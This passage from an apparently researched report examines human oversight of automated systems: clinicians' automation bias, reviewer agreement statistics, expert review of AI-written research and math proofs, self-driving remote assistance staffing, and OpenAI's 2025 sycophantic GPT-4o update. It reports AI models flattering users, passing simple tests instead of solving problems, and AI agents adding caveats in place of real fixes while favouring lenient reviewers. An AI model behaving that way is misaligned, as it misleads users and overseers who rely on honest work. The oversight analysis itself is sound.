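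Other medical studies mostly agree that training protects people from automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used written cases to compare this bias in 20 residents at two levels of radiology training. The odds ratio for the more advanced level was 0.09. Hypothetically, if the junior residents had followed bad advice half the time, the senior ones would have followed it about 8 per cent of the time. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

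*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI outputs more often. In a simulation it cites with 223 health professionals, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than no advice at all. Seniority doesn't always make a clear difference. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 intermediate and senior doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after getting a model's help. The benefit did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.10), but the study was too small to rule out a difference.

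Showing doctors a model's reasoning may not protect them from its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors attempted a diagnosis, saw a model's answer, tried again, and then saw its reasoning before a third attempt. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts were often no better than their first, or were worse, and seeing the reasoning did not remove this effect. The doctors tended to rate these answers neutrally or negatively, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong but couldn't correct it. The study's estimates are extremely imprecise.

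Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. These doctors were using the model to make diagnoses, not overseeing it, but the result matters for any overseer who can override a system, because a doctor who rejected the model's answers whenever she disagreed would have replaced many good answers with worse ones.

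### Loss of skill

Experts may also get worse at catching errors if they rely on AI every day. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients afterward. The study didn't assign doctors to AI at random, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the drop.

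If the effect is real, a hospital could hire experienced doctors to catch the software's mistakes, but working with the software would gradually erode the expertise they were hired for. The next generation might never acquire that expertise. A pharmacist who reads only the chats that a detector has flagged, with the suspicious sentence already highlighted, gets little practice at noticing suspicious sentences that haven't been flagged.

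An employer could reserve part of each week for unaided work, when the pharmacist would judge some replies before seeing the output of the detector or a critic model. This keeps her in practice, and a fall in her accuracy on these cases would show that she was losing the skill. It also guards against automation bias, because she has to make up her mind first.

### What agreement among clinicians means

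With planted bugs and simulated ratings, researchers know the right answer. Overseers usually don't, so they often judge reviewers by whether they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, which is why Husain recommends Cohen's kappa. When two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 replies and agree on 90, which gives a kappa of only 0.44, their verdicts look like this:

| | Second reviewer flags it | Second reviewer passes it |
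|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags it | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer passes it | 5 | 85 |

Between them they flagged 15 replies, but they agreed about only five of those.

In October 2025 OpenAI described its clinicians' agreement of 71 to 77 per cent as fair reliability, but it published neither a kappa nor the share of replies they judged undesirable. Kappa depends heavily on that share. The table assumes both clinicians in a pair flag the same share. If each flags 30 per cent, they agree by chance 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

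| Share of replies each clinician calls undesirable | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The clinicians' agreement ranged from moderate to little better than chance, even though all of them were experts. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so a panel might agree more often about ordinary ones.

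A simple model gives an idea of how far one clinician's verdict can be trusted. Suppose every reply is either acceptable or not, and each clinician is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 71 to 77 per cent then means that each clinician is right about 82 to 87 per cent of the time. If three clinicians were each right 85 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 94 per cent of the time. In practice, clinicians who trained in the same tradition may share mistakes, and some replies to a person in distress may have no single right verdict. Following Husain's advice to give one expert the last word would save money here, but that expert's mistakes would affect the whole system.

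Strong agreement does not prove that reviewers are right, either. If two inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment both followed the wrong suggestions, they would agree almost perfectly. A developer should therefore measure agreement on verdicts reviewers reach before seeing the model's advice or one another's answers.

The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on software that grades replies. The clinicians compared OpenAI's new model with GPT-4o, while the automated grader compared it with the previous version of GPT-5. The last column below is calculated from the grader's scores.

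| Type of conversation | Replies in the clinicians' comparison | Fall in undesired replies, according to clinicians | Fall in non-compliant replies, according to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 94% |

The different starting models may account for much of the gap. But the grader also checks replies against OpenAI's written description of good behaviour, and clinicians may object to something that description leaves out. OpenAI could test both explanations by having the grader and clinicians judge the same replies from the same two models, then asking the clinicians to explain every rejection of a reply the grader had passed.

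### Judging research by AI agents

Models can now attempt work that takes specialists months, and few people may be qualified to judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They then asked the people who should know those questions best, researchers who had written the papers, to review the agents' attempts.

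One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a certain kind of model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. It did the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost unaided. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

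Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same weaknesses. When the agents reviewed their own work, they never recommended acceptance, and in one review they criticised the leap that Nguyen objected to. But these reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, whereas the human experts knew which criticisms mattered. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats instead of starting again, and when the AI reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

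Knowing the specific question well seems to matter more here than general competence in the field. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. This implies that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so the two committees would have agreed 62.5 per cent of the time by chance, and their kappa was only about 0.33. Many conference reviewers read outside their own speciality, while Nguyen had spent months on the question.

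The method has obvious weaknesses. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was only two papers, although a run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Because both papers were bad, it is unclear whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

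An overseer could seldom repeat this arrangement, because users often ask questions that nobody has already spent months answering. But a developer could apply the idea to its model's most serious uses. For example, pharmacists who had just written a difficult review of their hospital's drug policy would be well placed to judge a model's attempt at the same task.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

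Mathematics offers a way to rely less on expert readers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One person reading a manuscript a day, which would be quick for research mathematics, would need about three years to finish, and nobody knows every field they cover.

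Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the check succeeds, mathematicians don't have to look for algebra mistakes. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), while the rest still depended on people to find mistakes.

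OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after it released 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae credits experts, while Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says that OpenAI identified it.

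Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Proof checkers cannot determine which results are worth a mathematician's time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his speciality. Only seven seemed relevant to him and just one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

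Lean also checks only what someone has written in Lean. Suppose a paper claims a result for all whole numbers, but the formal version covers only even ones. Lean will accept a sound proof about even numbers, and a reader who sees the word "verified" may think the whole claim has been proved. Somebody who understands the mathematics has to compare the paper's claim with the formal version.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch of this general kind in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The result is probably still correct, but a mathematician who learned the method from the paper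 would learn an argument that the computer hadn't checked.

With formal proof, experts therefore spend less time checking individual steps and more on whether the formal statement means what the paper claims, whether the result matters and whether anyone can understand it. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release says machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding and collective checking. Where no formal proof exists, experts still have to check the individual steps too. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

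These manuscripts came from a research exercise rather than a deployed product, and very little of what a chatbot tells its users can be formally proved. Software can still check parts of a reply. For example, it can apply the rule about lithium and painkillers to every conversation. A pharmacist then reads fewer replies but has to make sure the rule covers the right drugs and their brand names.

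### Subject knowledge and knowledge of AI failures

Training in a profession and practice at spotting AI failures help with different mistakes. Ditz and colleagues separate the two when they discuss who should oversee a system, and the experiments suggest that both matter. Some of OpenAI's contractors missed bugs because they didn't know a software library, and general advice about AI wouldn't have told them how that library behaved. The students in the programming experiment knew Python, but they might have done better if someone had warned them that the model had learned to pass simple tests.

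In the lithium case, a pharmacist knows that ibuprofen is dangerous for this woman. If the chatbot had also invented a recent guideline that allowed the combination, the pharmacist might have wondered whether her own knowledge was out of date. A colleague who knew that chatbots make up sources would have looked for the guideline. Automation bias grows as an output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so knowing a quick way to check may help as much as knowing the subject.

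Training in the use of AI might supply some of this knowledge. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model's help when they also receive such training. This evidence is tentative, and training that helps doctors use a model better may not teach them to catch its errors.

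Knowledge of AI failures also goes out of date faster than knowledge of pharmacology. Before their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy to predict what would happen. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did rush through their early exploration. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. A reviewer trained last year to look for broken code might now need to check whether working code answers the right question.

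The comparisons between experts and beginners described here all come from medicine, and none of them separates subject knowledge from knowledge of AI failures. A developer could test the two separately on its own product by planting errors, a method McAleese and colleagues used. Suppose it takes 200 sound replies about medicines and plants a pharmacological mistake, such as a dangerous dose, in 50 of them. In another 50, it plants a typical model failure, such as an invented source or a forgotten detail from earlier in the chat.

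Four groups would then review all 200 replies under the same time limit: pharmacists and generalists, each with and without training in spotting AI failures. The developer would count how many errors of each type each group caught and how many sound replies it wrongly flagged. If the trained generalists caught nearly all the model failures, the pharmacists could spend their time on the other errors. If only the trained pharmacists caught the invented sources, the developer would need reviewers who both know which guidelines exist and are trained to spot AI failures.

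Planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones, so the test would compare the groups but wouldn't show how many errors they miss in daily work. The developer would also have to repeat the test after major updates, with new errors based on the latest model's failures.

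## How seven self-driving companies staff remote assistance

Seven American companies that run self-driving vehicles have described in writing how they staff much the same oversight job. When a vehicle's software can't interpret a situation, the vehicle can contact a person in an office for advice. Most of the industry calls this remote assistance and the person an agent. Aurora, May Mobility and Tesla use their own employees. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about half of its agents in the Philippines, where it relies on vendors.

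The seven companies described their staffing after Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent them 14 questions on 3 February 2026. All seven replied by 26 March. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from the driverless truck company Aurora, addresses the questions one by one, while Nuro and Zoox sent short general letters. Because the companies were writing to a critic who was likely to publish their answers, the letters are good evidence of their rules but weaker evidence of their day-to-day practice.

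### How a vehicle gets advice

Waymo (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. When the car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agent studies the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.

Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car continues to make its own decisions while it waits, and it usually resolves the problem before the agent replies. If a suggestion arrives, the software compares it with what the sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent returns to a common pool, and the next request may come from a different car.

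Some requests are trivial, such as asking whether the cabin is clean. Others affect how the car drives. In a video that Waymo cites in its letter, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, and the agent proposes that it rejoin the road. Motional, another robotaxi company, says that when a pickup area is blocked, an agent might suggest two lane changes so that the car doesn't have to wait for the traffic to clear.

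Remote assistance is real-time oversight in the sense Gaube and colleagues use, but Waymo's agents don't monitor the cars and can respond only when the software requests help. If the software mistakes a school bus for a delivery van with high confidence, it won't request help, and no agent will learn of the error. Reviewers who read only the chats that a detector flags likewise miss any problems the detector doesn't flag.

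### The difference between advising and driving

Engineers call the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and accelerating the dynamic driving task. The vehicle's software does all of this work in remote assistance, while a person does it over a network in remote driving, or teleoperation. Under a 2023 best practice for remote assistance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, an agent may give information or advice, but the software determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

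The distinction matters because the connection has a delay, or latency. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a remote driver would brake about four metres late at 30 miles an hour. A car that has stopped for remote advice stays still during the delay, although a pedestrian may step out in front of it. Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds.

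### What the companies disclosed

The tables below combine the letters with figures that some companies later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) includes those figures.

| Company | Who employs the agents | Where they work | Driving licence | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US | Courses, shadowing and supervised practice; length not disclosed |
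| May Mobility | May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | Multi-day boot camp, simulations, then supervised work on private and public roads |
| Motional | Not clearly stated | Las Vegas | US, except for a few agents whose disabilities prevent them from getting one | About 60 days |
| Nuro | Not clearly stated | US; cities not disclosed | US | Details not disclosed |
| Tesla | Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | US, for at least three years | Classroom and driving instruction, simulated cases, sign-off by a team lead |
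| Waymo | Vendors in the Philippines; not stated for the US | Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities | Local, so Philippine for agents there | A test for each type of request; recertification every six months |
| Zoox | Not clearly stated | US; cities not disclosed | US | Follows California's rules; length not disclosed |

| Company | Shifts | One-way delay in milliseconds | Power over the vehicle |
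|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, three or four days a week | Not disclosed | Advice only |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140; worst case 500 | Suggests or approves driving choices |
| Motional | Not disclosed | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Approves the car's plan or suggests another |
| Nuro | Not disclosed | 200 | Advice only |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work | Not disclosed | Advice, small movements and, as a last resort, direct control up to 10 mph |
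| Waymo | About 9 hours | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Advice; a senior US team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | Worst case 333; average not disclosed | Advice only |

Working conditions differ even among companies that employ their own agents. Aurora's employees work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

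None of the seven requires professional expertise comparable to a pharmacist's. They mostly look for people who can drive, then train them. Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers, Tesla looks for ride-hailing experience, and May Mobility prefers applicants with a relevant degree. These remote assistants are closer to trained generalists than to domain experts, which is reasonable because most adults already know a good deal about driving. The difficult part of the job is probably recognising an unusual scene on a screen within seconds, which driving tests don't assess.

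### Waymo's two tiers

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It needs at least 294 full-time people to keep 70 desks staffed around the clock. If one of its four centres has an outage, the others can take over its work.

Waymo first acknowledged its overseas agents at a Senate hearing on 4 February. Two days later, CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) reported that the company had not said whether they were employees or contractors. Waymo mostly settled this in a letter of 17 February, where it wrote that "vendor partners" oversee the Philippine agents under Waymo's direct supervision, and that the vendors' supervisors work with Waymo's managers on quality checks. It didn't say in the letter who employs the agents in Arizona and Michigan.

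Ordinary agents at all four centres answer the cars' routine requests. Collisions and other emergencies go to the Event Response Team, Waymo's most senior agents, who all work in the United States. The team talks to police and passengers, arranges towing and collects data for regulators. This looks much like the split Husain and Sama recommend, with predictable work at a vendor and difficult work closer to the company. But Waymo describes its two tiers by seniority and location, so the senior team could be vendor staff too.

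Waymo's certification rules are the most detailed of the seven companies'. An agent has to pass a test for each type of request before answering a live one. The software gives agents only the tools for the types they have passed, and they can't alter their own test records. Training includes simulations built from recordings of real events. Waymo measures agents' correctness and handling time, and team leads coach them monthly. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain before returning to live work.

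These rules punish only mistakes that somebody notices. Waymo logs every exchange and has people check a sample, so a wrong answer outside the sample may go uncorrected unless it causes a problem on the road. Measuring handling time could also encourage agents to hurry, although Waymo hasn't said how much weight it gives to speed. Motional, too, measures how long its agents take to resolve a request.

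### What the TÜV SÜD audit checked

In 2025 TÜV SÜD, an international company that tests and certifies products, audited Waymo's remote assistance. Its auditors examined training, daily practice and cybersecurity, visited one centre for several days and considered whether the agents were giving advice rather than driving. According to Waymo, they confirmed that its policies and practices followed the AVSC's best practice. Waymo believes no other company had undergone such an audit.

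An outside auditor's visit to the operations floor is better evidence than a company's description of itself. But the auditors measured Waymo against a standard that the industry wrote, and Aurora says it "led the charge" in creating the definitions. Waymo doesn't say whether the auditors visited a centre in the Philippines or in the United States. It also doesn't report how often agents answer wrongly, and agents can make mistakes even at a centre that follows every recommended procedure.

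### Tesla's employees can move a car

Tesla says that all its agents are in-house employees. They can change a car's path, tell it to edge forward or back, and reboot its systems. If everything else has failed, they can drive it remotely. An agent can take over only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps its speed at 10 mph. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that an agent can quickly move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for emergency services or a Tesla employee to arrive.

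Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* contrasts Tesla's remote driving with Waymo, whose agents only advise. The difference is real but smaller than the headline suggests, because Waymo has built a tool that would let its senior team prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph, from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. By February, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Both companies reserve their most direct controls for staff in the United States.

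Tesla gives its agents the most power of the seven companies but doesn't disclose the delay on their connections. Employing the agents directly doesn't shorten that delay, and at 10 mph a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to matter beside a pedestrian. Tesla's software checks connection quality before it accepts commands, but outsiders can't tell how strict the check is.

### The school bus in Austin

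At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped across the street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required the car to wait. The fullest public account is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

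The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the error. In his report, Markey asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but he doesn't mention that the agent was in Michigan. The agent presumably had an American licence, since Waymo requires all its agents to hold a licence valid where they work. The delay at Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds, shorter than at its overseas centres. It would hardly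 explain the mistake, because the stop arms stayed out the whole time.

The NTSB does not name the agent's employer or say whether the agent belonged to the senior team. Waymo hasn't said who employs its agents in Michigan either, so the case isn't evidence against in-house staff or vendors. The NTSB also hasn't published what the agent could see, how long the agent took, or whether the sight of other cars driving past was misleading.

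The error weakens an assurance that all seven companies gave Markey, that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard works best when an agent suggests a path, because the software can detect a cyclist in the way and wait. In Austin, the car sent the agent a factual question that its software could not answer confidently, so it had little to check the "No" against. An agent's answer may matter most in such cases, because the car is less able to correct it.

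The question also seems simple because it needs only a yes or a no. A company that assigns work by apparent difficulty might give it to its newest agents, although a wrong answer could put a child in front of a moving car. Waymo would do better to route requests by the harm a mistake could do. For the riskiest yes-or-no questions, it could ask two agents and keep the car still unless they agree. If each agent wrongly answered "No" one time in 100, and their errors were independent, both would do so one time in 10,000. Their errors wouldn't be fully independent, because both agents would see the same poor image. The second check would also make some cars block traffic for a few seconds longer.

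Before this mistake, Texas officials had already counted at least 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Better advice from the agent in Novi might have prevented one more violation, but it would not have fixed the software.

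In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing traffic. He asks whether Waymo knew about the violations before the public did. In a city without such cameras, a remote assistant's wrong "No" would look like any other entry in Waymo's log, and someone would have to replay the scene to find the error.

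### Markey's objections and Waymo's replies

At the February hearing, Markey called the use of agents in the Philippines "completely unacceptable", according to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo and says remote assistance is nothing new. His three main objections are the delay, the licences and the risk of an attack.

In its letter of 3 February, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) warned that a distant agent may see images that are already out of date. Waymo replied that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, noting that its two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office responded in its report that, by Waymo's own figures, the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer than from the American centres.

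Both are right about the numbers, but the difference is a tenth of a second each way. If an agent needs five seconds to study a scene and answer, working from the Philippines makes the exchange about 4 per cent longer. The added delay would be a serious handicap for a remote driver, but for an agent advising a stopped car it matters far less than the time spent looking and thinking. Markey's report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

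The objection about licences is stronger. Markey argues that a Philippine licence can't show that someone knows American traffic law, and an agent who didn't know what a school bus's stop arm meant could give dangerous advice no matter how long she looked. Waymo says it trains the Philippine agents on local road rules and requires good English, a clean driving record and regular drug tests. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) says that all agents also pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Waymo could largely answer Markey by publishing how agents in both countries score on the same test of American road rules.

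Markey also fears sabotage. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his warning that overseas centres "may be more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors", who might gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Waymo lists encrypted connections, hardware login keys and restricted building access as safeguards, and notes that its cars can reject advice. Since the agents can't steer, "driver-like" overstates what an attacker could do. But the Austin car acted on a false answer, so someone who captured a centre could probably mislead at least some of the cars that requested help. An attacker inside an American centre could do the same, and the letters give no way to compare the sites' security.

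### The promised bill and the investigations

On 31 March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for agents' location and qualifications, for delay, and for what companies must report. He doesn't appear to have introduced it yet. A later release (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) lists his March report and two earlier bills on self-driving vehicles, but no bill on remote operators.

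A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would go further on driverless trucks by requiring all their remote assistants to work in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The rule would not apply to Waymo's robotaxis, and Aurora's remote assistants already work in Texas and Pennsylvania. Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the country when Markey wrote his letter.

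The NTSB's investigation was still open in March, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) mentioned it in November without reporting any result. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can lead to mandatory recalls.

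On 9 November NHTSA announced that it was examining whether Waymo's recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

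### Why nobody can compare the error rates

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its agents step in. May Mobility and Waymo called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla invoked trade secrets. Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering at George Mason University, suspects the companies are withholding the figures because they would show how far the vehicles are from true autonomy, Futurism reports. Waymo argues that the number of requests means little because its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers.

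Waymo's other figures narrow the range only slightly. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 trips. If the average request took an agent 20 seconds, which is a guess, agents could handle no more than about five requests per trip. The true number must be lower because agents spend some of their shifts waiting, but it could be one request per trip or one per hundred trips.

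Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. The drop suggests that its software has improved, but Motional hasn't published the total number of interactions, so it's unclear whether its agents help with fewer obstacles. If the total had grown fifteenfold, they would be helping with as many as before.

Outsiders can't calculate how often remote agents give wrong answers. The companies have withheld the total number of answers, and outsiders learn of wrong ones only when cases come to light. Crash reports don't reveal all the errors, since a wrong answer like the one in Austin may cause no crash. Motional says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles. Without the number of requests, outsiders can't tell whether that record reflects good agents or very few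 questions.

Even complete totals could mislead if one group of agents handled harder cases. In a hypothetical example, a company's employees and its vendor's agents each answer 1 in 1,000 simple requests and 1 in 100 hard requests wrongly. The group with the larger share of hard requests would have the higher overall error rate, even though both are equally good.

| | Vendor's agents | Employees |
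|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 95,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong answers to simple requests | 95 | 20 |
| Hard requests | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong answers to hard requests | 50 | 300 |
| Overall error rate | 0.15% | 0.64% |

The employees appear more than four times as error-prone only because they get most of the hard requests. Waymo's two tiers would distort a comparison in the same way. Comparisons between companies would also be distorted if their cars request help at different moments, because a cautious car sends many easy requests, which makes its agents look accurate.

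Waymo could make a fairer comparison with its own records. Its system gives each request to an available agent with the right certificate, so where centres in both countries handle the same type of request, chance largely determines who answers. Waymo could replay a random sample of those requests and have experienced people judge the answers without knowing which centre gave them. It would also have to compare requests from similar times of day and identify each agent's employer, or it would be measuring location rather than type of employment.

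Waymo would need about 23,500 checked answers from each group to distinguish an error rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 at the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power). A test with difficult recordings would need fewer answers. If one group got 10 per cent of them wrong and the other 20 per cent, about 200 answers from each would normally be enough to detect the difference, provided that they came from many different agents. Waymo already uses recordings of real events for training, so it has most of the material for such a test.

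## Whether the people who find a problem can change the system

A correct verdict protects users only if somebody acts on it. One argument for in-house review is that employees can get a fault fixed more easily than vendor staff, because they know the managers and work beside the engineers. Four cases at OpenAI test part of that argument. Employees found or confirmed the problem each time, but in only one case did OpenAI act on their findings before the problem affected anyone outside the company.

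### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shape the model in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks the ratings helped to weaken the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

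Before the launch, OpenAI's own experts talked to the model in sessions they call "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process didn't test for it. The other test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

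OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It doesn't name who decided. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and late that night staff changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The testers who had sensed the problem before the launch could only give an opinion, although OpenAI could change the system within hours once it accepted that there was a problem.

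The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are common and it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and overruling them all on a hunch feels risky.

An invented example illustrates how far a company can rely on testers' hunches. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 35 faulty ones and 190 sound ones. A company that cancelled all of these would lose more than five sound updates for each faulty one it stopped.

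Delaying an update for a week does much less harm than cancelling it. If the extra week would expose the fault, waiting is worthwhile whenever a bad launch does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as a needless delay. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so waiting a week would have done it little harm.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is the testers' judgement and users seem happy. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes try a model on volunteer users first.

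### The Tumbler Ridge account

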